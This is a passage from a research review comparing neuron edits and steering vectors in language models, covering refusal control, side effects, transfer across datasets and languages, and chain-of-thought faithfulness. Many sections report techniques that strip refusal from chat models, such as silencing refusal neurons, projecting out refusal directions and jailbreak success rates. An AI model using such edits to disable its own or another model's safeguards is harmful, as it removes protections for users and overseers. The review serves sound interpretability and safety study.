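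Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters on grammar, sentiment, factual and name-prediction tasks. At the last hidden state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS, trained in its usual way, typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they trained it to match the effect of changing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, the typical error was 3%.

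In earlier layers of six small models, the usual version of distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. It changed the output at 4,300 locations where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state at each location removed most of the excess, so it came mainly from the training objective.

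The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so although a large excess is a warning, a normal effect does not show that a direction is the one the model uses. In Makelov's network, for example, patching the mixture of neurons 1 and 2 has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the comparison would not flag it.

How a direction is found matters here. Outside the name-prediction task, patching along an untrained difference in means had a total effect 0.88 times that of patching the whole state. The difference-in-means directions that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal may therefore be less exposed to this problem than directions trained to cause or prevent refusal, such as Wollschläger's. This inference is tentative because Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped hidden states between inputs in base models, and they warn that their figures do not carry over to ablation or steering.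 They also raise the untested possibility that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour could suppress it by a route the model does not normally use. The model's own mechanism would remain in place, and a different prompt might still activate it.

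## Control and side effects when neurons and directions are compared

Silencing a small set of neurons and adding a vector to the hidden state can both reduce refusal, so the choice between them depends partly on what else each edit damages. Most studies of side effects tested only one kind of edit. In the few that tried both on the same models, the results depend heavily on the strength of each edit.

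### Silencing neurons or adding a vector

The most direct comparison comes from Herring and colleagues at the AI company Nous Research. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution (CNA), is a difference in means taken one neuron at a time. If aⱼ(p) is neuron j's activation at the last token of prompt p, CNA computes

δⱼ = (average of aⱼ over harmful prompts) − (average of aⱼ over harmless prompts)

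and selects the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest differences in either direction, leaving out neurons that are highly active on almost any text. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 459 neurons. The researchers then silence these neurons or scale their activations up or down.

They compared CNA with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a multiple of a difference in means to the hidden state. The table shows the results of applying each method at full strength to eight chat models and giving the models about 100 harmful requests. "Quality" is the fraction of word sequences in a reply that don't repeat earlier ones.

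| Model | Refusals, unedited | Refusals, CNA | Quality, CNA | Refusals, CAA | Quality, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 20% | 0.98 | 0% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 26% | 0.98 | 0% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 0.97 | 38% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 12% | 0.98 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 97% | 26% | 0.98 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93% | 34% | 0.98 | 0% | 0.84 |
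| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 13% | 0.98 | 5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% | 5% | 0.98 | 98% | 0.41 |

CNA kept quality above 0.96 in every model, while CAA pushed it below 0.60 in six of the eight. Average MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of its starting value at every strength of CNA, but fell almost to zero under full-strength CAA. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving readable answers.

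The gap is much smaller at moderate strengths. Herring and colleagues report that CAA reduced refusals about as much as CNA did at those strengths, and that its output quality fell sharply only above half strength.

### Problems with the comparison

The strength scales for CNA and CAA both run from 0 to 1 but measure different things. At full strength, CNA silences the chosen neurons, so it can remove only what they were contributing. Full-strength CAA uses the largest multiple of the vector that the researchers tried. They do not report how far either edit moved the hidden state. Adding a whole difference in means does not always break a model, since Gemma 7B still wrote fluent refusals when Arditi and colleagues did this at one layer. The collapse under CAA may therefore depend on details such as the number of layers or tokens steered.

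Similar changes in behaviour can also come from very different edits. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two ways of changing a model's answer in a task where it tracks a changing state. One used a function vector and produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. The other rewrote the part of the hidden state that stores the task's current state, and succeeded in 80%. The function vector's edit was 2.19 times as large, and the typical cosine between the two edits was 0.25.

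The quality score is also weak because it detects only repetition. A fluent reply on the wrong subject scores well, as does a string of unrelated words. The researchers counted refusals with a keyword classifier, which they say sometimes misclassified broken text as refusal. That explains why full-strength CAA appears to make Qwen 2.5 72B refuse 98% of requests. Some of the 0% figures in the CAA column may reflect the opposite error, with gibberish counted as compliance.

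Herring and colleagues also had a language model score the replies with StrongREJECT, a rubric on which 0 means refusal and 1 means compliance. In a separate test, silencing the neurons had lowered keyword refusals by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models, but the rubric scores rose by only 6% and 31% on average. Many replies must have contained no refusal phrases yet given the user little of what they asked for.

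One possible explanation is that silencing the refusal neurons partly suppresses the stock phrases that the classifier looks for. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the 200 highest-ranked refusal neurons were in the last three of 16 layers, where neurons act almost directly on the scores for output words. This pattern is not specific to refusal, as CNA also found mostly late-layer neurons for naming capital cities (86.5%) and for subject-verb agreement (82.5%). Ranking neurons by raw differences probably favours layers where activations are large.

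Unedited Llama 3.2 1B refused 43% of requests in the comparison with CAA and 90% in the separate test. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the smaller set of prompts they used to find neurons for the comparison. But the choice of neurons cannot affect an unedited model, so something else must have differed between the tests. The 47-point gap is as large as many of the effects they report. They also report no random-neuron control.

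### Base models

Herring and colleagues also applied CNA to the base version of each model. It again found mostly late-layer neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but editing them rarely changed refusal. When the researchers asked how to pick a lock, doubling the chosen neurons' activations made the 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model refuse more firmly, but only changed the wording and content of the base model's text. They conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into one that controls whether the model refuses.

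Silencing the neurons was a weak test because most base models rarely refused anyway. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the base model that refused most, refusals fell from 35% to 21%, which is a noticeable effect. The doubling test is more informative, but it is supported only by a handful of sample replies.

The refusal neurons in the base and chat versions were similar mainly in where they were and how they responded. Of the top 200, the two versions shared only 17 in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 in Qwen 2.5 3B. That is more than expected by chance, but fine-tuning had replaced most of the set. The results are good evidence that late layers distinguish harmful from harmless text before safety training, but weaker evidence that the same neurons later acquire a new function.

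### When one neuron can change behaviour

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why some edits control a behaviour and others destroy the output. The theory covers edits that add t times a neuron's write vector w to the hidden state x. Later blocks normalise the hidden state before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction rather than its length. The edit's effect therefore depends mainly on how far it turns x towards w.

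The two vectors usually start out almost perpendicular, so x and tw form the short sides of a right triangle. If θ is the angle between the edited state and w, then

cos θ = t‖w‖ / √(‖x‖² + t²‖w‖²) = g/√(1 + g²), where g = t/B and B = ‖x‖/‖w‖.

Liu calls t the dose and B the coherence budget (and writes r and v for x and w). At a dose of B, the added vector is as long as the hidden state. As the dose rises, the behaviour changes when cos θ reaches a trigger value, and the output breaks down when cos θ reaches a ceiling. An experimenter can control the behaviour cleanly only if cos θ reaches the trigger before the ceiling. The trigger was about 0.45 for refusal and about 0.3 for changing the language of a reply or turning addition into multiplication.

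The output collapses at a dose of kB, where the collapse coefficient k depends mainly on the model family. For example, if ‖x‖ = 100 and ‖w‖ = 2, then B = 50. A dose of 25 gives g = 0.5 and cos θ = 0.45, which is just enough to change refusal. If k is 1.5, the output collapses at a dose of 75, where cos θ is 0.83, so doses between 25 and 75 change refusal without collapse. If k is 0.31, the output collapses at a dose of 15.5 (cos θ = 0.30), which is below the dose of 25 needed to change refusal.

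A fixed dose can therefore make the same kind of neuron look useful in one layer and destructive in another. For example, in an earlier layer with ‖x‖ = 20, B would be 10 and the dose of 25 would give cos θ = 0.93, which is above the ceiling even when k is 1.5.

To estimate k, Liu increased the dose on 24 random neurons in each model until the model's output collapsed. The average estimates were between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. Liu's explanation is that almost all the length of Gemma's hidden state lies along one dimension, so a small push overwhelms the other dimensions. This is hard to test with only one fragile model, and across all eight models the correlation between k and how widely the length is spread was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden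 state, which kept cos θ at or below 0.19 however active Liu made a single neuron.

### Testing the predictions

Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, because clean control means that the behaviour changes before the output collapses. The rule becomes informative if it can predict what will happen to an untested neuron. Liu recorded predictions for 15 neurons linked to safety behaviour before running the experiments, and correctly predicted whether the neuron could control its behaviour for 11 of them. Ten of the 15 could, so predicting success every time would have given only one fewer correct answer, which makes the result very little evidence for the rule.

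Liu puts more weight on the predicted ceilings, which were off by an average of 0.14, or about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. But B cancels out of this prediction. The ceiling is

k/√(1 + k²)

so, apart from a correction for depth, every neuron in a model family gets the same predicted value. The result is evidence that families differ in how fragile they are. It does not show that the theory can tell apart two neurons in the same model. B is more useful for predicting the dose at which the output collapses, and explained between 25% and 97% of the variation in that dose within a model.

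The trigger still has to be measured, because Liu has no formula that predicts it from the weights. Under a rule fixed in advance, some failures also do not count against the theory. If a neuron never changes the behaviour at any dose that leaves the text readable, Liu counts this as a separate outcome.

Liu uses the theory to explain the results of Herring and colleagues, arguing that silencing neurons is a small dose and that strong steering exceeds the ceiling. This is plausible, but Liu tested only single neurons' write vectors and leaves steering vectors to future work.

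Dose alone also does not explain why doubling the same neurons can do more harm than silencing them, because both changes move the hidden state the same distance, in opposite directions. In *Model Neuroscience*, a web article about CNA, Nous Research says that amplification still degrades quality and calls the difference an open question.

Compounding could account for the difference. Suppose each neuron in a chain copies the activation of the one before it, and all start at 1. If the experimenter doubles every neuron's activation, the first rises to 2, the second to 4 and the tenth to 1,024. Silencing cannot compound in this way, because it sets every activation to 0, which lowers each by only 1.

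### Controllers that gradients miss

The same theory may explain why gradient methods might overlook neurons that control a behaviour. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but some effects appear only with a larger one. Suppose a later neuron activates only when its input exceeds 0.4, and editing an earlier neuron raises that input from 0 to t. The gradient at t = 0 is zero, so the edited neuron looks irrelevant, even though raising t to 0.5 would activate the later neuron.

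Liu compared two lists of neurons in Qwen 2.5 3B, the 20 with the largest gradients and 19 chosen by a filter that removes neurons likely to break the output. The filtered list contained all four neurons already known to control refusal, while the gradient list contained none. The best neuron on the filtered list turned refusals into fluent replies on 20 of 24 requests, compared with 6 of 24 for the best neuron on the gradient list.

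The recovery of all four is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu generally finds candidates by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and a filter built on similar methods should find them again. This problem does not affect the difference between 6 and 20. Liu applies the conclusion only to gradients for the next token, not to integrated gradients.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) applies integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (the family that includes RelP) to rows of weight matrices. Both methods were 100 to 10,000 times more accurate at finding rows the model could do without than ranking rows by activation, by size or at random. Editing rows chosen by either method made models refuse hateful and criminal requests, but editing random rows in the same layers did not. The two methods chose mostly different rows, which is further evidence that such sets are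 not unique.

Liu's experiments also show why a lower refusal rate is an incomplete measure of control. Of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could reduce refusal, only three led to replies with specific, usable content. With one of the others, the model replied fluently to 62% of requests, but none of the replies contained anything usable. Replies like these could explain why the StrongREJECT scores rose so little after CNA.

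### Steering against prompting

Whether either kind of edit is worth using also depends on the alternatives, the simplest of which is a better prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with edits on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

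The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and relevant reply that lacks the concept scores 0. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table also shows how well each method detects concepts in text, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection score (0–1) |
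|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered better than every method that edits activations. The linear classifier detected concepts almost as well as any other method but was one of the worst at steering. Bajwa and Poesio later found the same gap between detection and steering for deception and high-stakes situations.

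The SAE result partly tests the feature descriptions, because Wu, Arora and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features. Many of these refer to particular words rather than broader ideas. A feature with a wrong description will fail to produce the concept even if it steers well towards something else. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts are very narrow. Success at working them into a reply may be weak evidence of control over refusal or deception.

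Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents an edit trained to imitate what a prompt does to the model's activations. The edit beat prompting in two of the four AxBench settings, but the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAE features can outperform simple baselines when the experimenter chooses a steering strength for each feature. Its search covers 20 strengths, while the prompts have nothing to tune. Picking the best of 20 noisy scores favours steering unless the experimenter chooses the strength on one set of instructions and tests it on another, as the AxBench team did.

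AxBench did not include any methods that edit MLP neurons, so it cannot settle whether neurons or directions are better to edit. It also measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench's only checks outside the target concept are instruction following and fluency. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that AxBench does not test whether steering towards one concept changes others.

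### Changing one fact and leaving its neighbours alone

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes a stricter test of selectivity. In one task, the model completes sentences about a city's country, continent or language. The experimenter patches in part of the hidden state from a sentence about another city to change one of these attributes. In half of the tests, the sentence is about a different attribute and the answer should stay the same, so an edit that changes all three attributes scores poorly.

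The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over the three attributes and all tested layers. In every row except the first, what to patch was learned from labelled examples.

| What the researchers patched | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 47% | 49% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 56% |
| Selected hidden-state coordinates | 58% | 60% |
| Learned directions (DAS) | 65% | 65% |

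Learned directions did best here and in most of the other tasks, but no method reliably found the digit that a model might carry in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions are generally better units than single coordinates.

That conclusion does not extend to MLP neurons, because MIB's "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates. DAS also has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from the labelled examples, while the other methods can only select from existing units.

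### Limiting side effects while choosing the edit

*CANS* (capability-preserving neuron steering; Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage from an edit before choosing it, whereas most methods measure the damage afterwards. It gives every MLP neuron its own multiplier, 1 + dⱼ, and uses gradients to estimate the benefit bⱼ of increasing that multiplier and the damage Fⱼ from changing it. For safety, the benefit is a higher probability of phrases such as "not ethical" in the model's own refusals. The damage is the change in the model's predictions when it continues ordinary Wikipedia text.

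CANS then solves

maximise Σ bⱼdⱼ, subject to ½ Σ (Fⱼ + λ)dⱼ² ≤ ε

where ε limits the total disturbance and λ prevents extreme changes to neurons with a very small estimated cost. The best dⱼ is proportional to bⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ). Suppose one neuron has b = 2 and F + λ = 8, and another has b = 1 and F + λ = 1. The first is twice as helpful but gets only a quarter as large a change, because it matters much more to ordinary text.

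Wu, Xie and colleagues compared CANS with supervised fine-tuning, CAA and several neuron methods. The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench that succeeded, and an average score on tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. For each steering method, the figures come from the setting that allowed the fewest harmful answers.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, harmful answers | Llama 3 8B, ability | Qwen3 4B, harmful answers | Qwen3 4B, ability |
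|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 68.9 | 15.5% | 74.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.8% | 65.1 | 8.0% | 74.1 |
| CAA | 14.8% | 60.2 | 14.0% | 65.1 |
| Activation patching (Chen and colleagues) | 13.5% | 69.1 | 16.5% | 74.2 |
| Fine-tuning of safety neurons (Zhao and colleagues) | 7.3% | 66.8 | 15.8% | 74.1 |
| H-neurons (Gao and colleagues) | 8.3% | 63.6 | 16.8% | 74.3 |
| Equal scaling of neurons with high gradients | 1.3% | 60.3 | 1.5% | 71.6 |
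| CANS | 1.0% | 65.3 | 1.8% | 73.4 |

CANS nearly eliminated harmful answers but reduced ability by 3.6 points in Llama and 1.1 in Qwen. Equal scaling, the most informative comparison, also uses gradients to choose neurons but doesn't account for how much changing them degrades ordinary text. It was about as effective against harmful requests but reduced ability by 8.6 points in Llama and 2.9 in Qwen. Accounting for the effect on ordinary text therefore seems to help preserve ability, although the two methods also differ in how many neurons they change.

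This success is consistent with Liu's finding that gradients miss controllers. CANS makes many limited changes whose effects gradients can predict fairly well, whereas Liu looks for one neuron that can change the behaviour on its own.

The CAA results are weaker evidence about directions in general. CAA hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, even though researchers chose its layer using questions from the final test. Arditi and colleagues, among others, easily induced refusal by adding a difference in means, so a stronger direction method would probably have done better here. The H-neurons method was also used outside its original purpose, which was to reduce hallucination.

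The ability tests do not cover the side effects most likely to follow from promoting refusal. Wu, Xie and colleagues did not measure how often the model refused harmless questions that sound alarming, and they tested harmful requests without jailbreak prompts. The lack of jailbreak tests matters because Goyal and Daumé found that steering could leave ordinary refusals largely intact while making a model much easier to jailbreak.

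The hallucination results need similar caution. In Llama 3.1 8B, CANS lowered the share of false answers on TruthfulQA from 17.8% to 0.8%, while ability fell by only 0.06 points. But TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, and the examples CANS promotes include that reply. Without a measure of how informative the answers were, it is unclear whether the model became more accurate or just more reluctant to answer. In Qwen3 4B, false answers fell only from 32.5% to 29.8%, and both fine-tuning and the H-neurons method reduced them slightly more.

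### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Comparing two methods at full strength can be misleading, so researchers should vary the strength of both and compare side effects where the change in behaviour is the same. Suppose a neuron edit at full strength removes 60 refusals and lowers the model's MMLU score by one point, while a vector at full strength removes 90 and lowers the score by 20 points. If the vector at half strength also removes 60 refusals and lowers the score by one point, the two methods are equally good at that level of control, even though the neuron edit looks much safer at full strength.

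The two methods should also be given the same prompts for finding neurons or directions, the same amount of tuning, and a final test set that was not used in tuning. Tuning matters because the choice of layer can decide whether a vector works at all. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a vector meant to change the answer "London" to "Paris" worked at a layer chosen by a diagnostic test but had no effect at the middle layer of either model.

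*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives a useful procedure for setting the strength of CAA edits. It measures each edit's size relative to the typical length of the hidden state at that layer, chooses a strength that keeps the loss of ability within set limits, and fixes that strength before the final tests. The same procedure would work for neurons. The final tests should include jailbreaks and harmless requests, and should use a judge that distinguishes between refusals, useful answers and broken text.

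A further control would test whether neuron edits do less damage because they are selective or just because they make a smaller change. Silencing a set of neurons changes a layer's output by a different amount for each token. An experimenter could average this change over many tokens and add the result as a fixed vector at the same layer. The two edits would then have the same average effect on that layer's output, but only the neuron edit would vary with the token. If the neuron edit still did less damage for the same change in refusal, that would be good evidence for editing neurons. None of the comparisons above includes this control.

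## Transfer across datasets, languages and chains of thought

Even a fair comparison on one set of prompts would not show how each edit behaves on prompts from other sources. Three things can transfer. A second search on new data may find the same unit, meaning the same neurons or nearly the same direction. An edit of the same size may produce about the same change. The behaviour may change as intended, whichever units carry the change. One kind of transfer can occur without the others. For example, the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues found using one dataset also detected false answers in another, although a search on the second dataset had found entirely different neurons.

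### Questions that steering moves the wrong way

Steering can fail even on new questions from the dataset that supplied the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. Each behaviour has a set of two-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, using the score

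m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. A vector unrelated to the behaviour might lower m about half the time, so the worst vectors did no better than chance on this measure.

The training examples give some warning of this. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two hidden states for question i, and let s be the steering vector, which is the average of all the Δᵢ. If every Δᵢ has the same length L, their average cosine with s is

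‖s‖ / L

For the easiest behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as s, which implies an average cosine near 0.5. For the hardest behaviours, it was more than four times as long, which implies a cosine below 0.25. In those cases, s is what remains after the differences mostly cancel out. Steering was also less reliable when the two groups of hidden states overlapped along s.

Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. Logistic regression learned a direction that almost completely separated the groups that overlapped along s. This is weak evidence of a better direction, because a plane in a 4,096-dimensional space can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

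Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others, so better prompts did not solve the problem. The vectors' effects on individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. A developer who swaps one vector for another with the same average effect can therefore get failures on different questions.

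Steering vectors can have similar effects even when their directions are unrelated. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two methods of building vectors for an author's writing style. Average cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.05 to −0.03, but both sets were about equally effective for imitating the style.

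### New kinds of question

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from two-choice questions about personality traits, political bias and safety behaviours such as power-seeking. On held-out questions of the same kind, the vectors worked up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. Beyond that, the effect declined and the models began to write gibberish, so a strength that worked in the larger model could be too high for the smaller one.

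The team then wrote 540 new questions similar to those a deployed model might receive. Half asked the model to choose between two options, and half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated each reply for the target behaviour and for coherence. The product of the two ratings showed no obvious benefit from steering at any strength.

This failure has at least two possible causes. The new questions covered different subject matter, and they required written replies, whereas the vectors came from the hidden state at an answer letter such as "(A)". Bajwa and Poesio saw a similar gap when steering changed a model's judgement of a transcript but barely changed the model's own conduct. Averaging could also have hidden some successes, since effects on the original questions varied considerably between behaviours. Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal directions carry over to new harmful requests, so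 the failure does not extend to every behaviour.

### The effect depends on where the vector is used

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their chain of thought. The team steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to mention the cue more often.

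Only the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, responded reliably to steering. Steering raised the share of its chains of thought that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning left out the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The gain on GPQA was small because steering added a mention in 22% of cases but removed one in 16%. In Braun's experiments, too, the average hid many cases that moved the wrong way.

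The team next applied a vector from each setting in the others, first across four cues and then across the three datasets. When they used a vector from setting A in setting E, its effect correlated strongly with how well E's own vector worked in E (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well A's vector had worked in A (0.11 and 0.22). Shared noise inflates the higher correlations because both measurements in E use the same questions. When the team took these measurements on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, and they attribute the rest of the drop to the smaller samples.

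To a first approximation, adding α times a vector v from setting A changes the outcome in setting E by

α(g_E · v_A)

where g_E is the gradient of the outcome in E. The results fit a picture in which most of the vectors had a similar component along g_E, while the gradient itself was large in some settings and close to zero in others. A vector could then fail where it originated and succeed elsewhere. This happened in Qwen 3.5 9B, where vectors from MMLU and BBH had little effect on their own datasets but raised mentions of the cue on GPQA.

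The angles between the vectors did not reliably predict whether a vector would work on other datasets. In Gemma 3 12B, the BBH vector worked on other datasets without pointing in the same direction as their vectors. In Qwen, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but mostly ineffective. The Gemma result is less surprising given that Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each setting and took the BBH vector from an early one. The same direction can represent different things at different layers.

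The separate layers also make it hard to say why MMLU was easier to steer than GPQA. They are less likely to explain the transfer pattern, because the team kept each vector at its own layer when moving it to a new setting. More seriously, the experiments did not test steering with random vectors. If the effect hardly depends on which setting a vector came from, a random vector might work almost as well.

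Braun, Hao's team and Nguyen's team showed that directions can be unreliable on new questions. None of them edited neurons, so their results don't show whether editing neurons would be more reliable.

### Safety neurons shared across languages

Models usually refuse harmful requests more consistently in English than in languages with less training data. If the same units controlled refusal in every language, developers could strengthen them once instead of separately for each language. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such units in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their "neurons" are rows of the attention query, key and value matrices and columns of the attention output matrix, not MLP neurons.

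Each neuron's score was how far the model's output embedding moved when that neuron was switched off. In each language, the safety neurons were those that scored in the top 3% on 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals, but not in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary requests. The two top-3% lists overlapped by more than 90%, so fewer than 0.3% of all neurons remained. A language's shared safety neurons are those also in the English set.

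The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) when each set of neurons is switched off. Each random set has as many neurons as the set listed before it. The figures for shared neurons exclude English.

| Model and benchmark | Each language's safety neurons | Random | Neurons shared with English | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
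| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | +25.9 | −0.2 | +9.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | +32.6 | +2.7 | +11.9 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | +36.8 | +1.3 | +6.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | +36.0 | +2.8 | +5.7 | +1.4 |

The shared neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But switching them off produced only 16% to 37% of the larger safety loss, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues call the two losses comparable. Most of the larger loss came from neurons that a language does not share with English, or from switching off more neurons at once.

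*Safety Kernel* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the same two models. Its units are output coordinates of feed-forward matrices. The coordinates shared across languages make up 0.12% to 0.15% of the total, against about 0.55% for the language-by-language sets. Suppressing only the shared coordinates reproduced most of the loss of safety. Feed-forward units may be less tied to a language than attention units, although the two papers also selected their units differently.

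Two other papers support the idea that languages share some safety neurons. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), disrupting selected pathways between safety neurons in successive layers weakened refusal in languages with less training data, while disrupting the same number of random pathways did not. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that multiplying the activations of English safety neurons by a constant reduced harmful replies in several other languages.

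### Training the English neurons

Zhang, Xie and colleagues then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, on translated pairs of jailbreak prompts and refusals. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over languages, for this method, for training the same neurons on English data alone, and for training an equal number of random neurons on the translated data.

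| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Safety neurons, English data | Random neurons, translated data | Safety neurons, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
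| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 2.2% |

Training selected neurons worked better than training random ones in every row. But in Gemma and Llama, random neurons gave more than 60% of the improvement, so much of it came from the translated data. Training on English data alone gave erratic results and made Gemma much less safe. Sharing some neurons with English was evidently not enough for English training to carry over to other languages.

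The strongest evidence of transfer is that when the team trained Llama without any safety data in the test language, attack success in that language still fell by 61% to 89%, depending on the language and benchmark. In Bengali, it fell from over 65% to about 13–15%. However, the team compared these models only with the untrained one, and training random neurons or the whole model on the other languages might have reduced attack success just as much. The numerical tests cover mathematics and general knowledge but not refusals of harmless requests, which broad training on refusals could easily increase.

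### Safety features tied to a language

An edit that carries over to another language can still damage the model's use of that language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied this with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using eight languages. For each language and layer, they found the five features that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a safe one, and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. They compared two sets of features A and B by the directions they write to the hidden state:

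similarity = average over i in A of the largest cosine(wᵢ, wⱼ) for any j in B

In Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted harm overlapped most with language features in late layers, where the safety signal was also strongest. In Gemma, the two sets of features stayed largely separate. Removing the harm features for Hindi prompts made all three models give fewer harmful replies. But Llama and Qwen, where the similarity between harm and language features was above 0.5, also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma, where it was 0.04, kept writing in Hindi. Replies were fully fluent 76% of the time in Llama, 79% in Qwen and 95% in Gemma.

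A second experiment replaced the Vietnamese features that predict harm with the Chinese ones and removed the Vietnamese features that predict safe replies. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese safety features | Harmful replies | Text in Vietnamese | Fully fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | −6.3 | −0.4 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | −1.9 | −5.1 | 90% |
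| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | −4.0 | −61.3 | 64% |

Three models are few for a claim about prediction, and Gemma's SAEs came from a different source, which could affect the similarities. Llama is the most informative case because it lost much of its Hindi, where the similarity was high, but almost none of its Vietnamese, where it was low, so it is not simply hard to edit. It is less clear why removing features linked to safe replies should make replies safer, though the SAE's imperfect reconstruction may account for part of the change.

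When Upadhyaya and Sikdar used safety features orthogonal to the language features, the model kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful replies fell by 12.4% of their original rate instead of 20.4%.

### Refusal directions across languages

In late layers, English safety features were the least similar to those of other languages in all three models. This seems to conflict with results for refusal directions. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) computed separate refusal directions from English, Arabic and Hindi prompts. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.81 to 0.98. Projecting out one language's direction reversed 33% to 92% of refusals in another, while a random direction reversed none. The paper also found that a refusal direction from one script may not control refusals in another.

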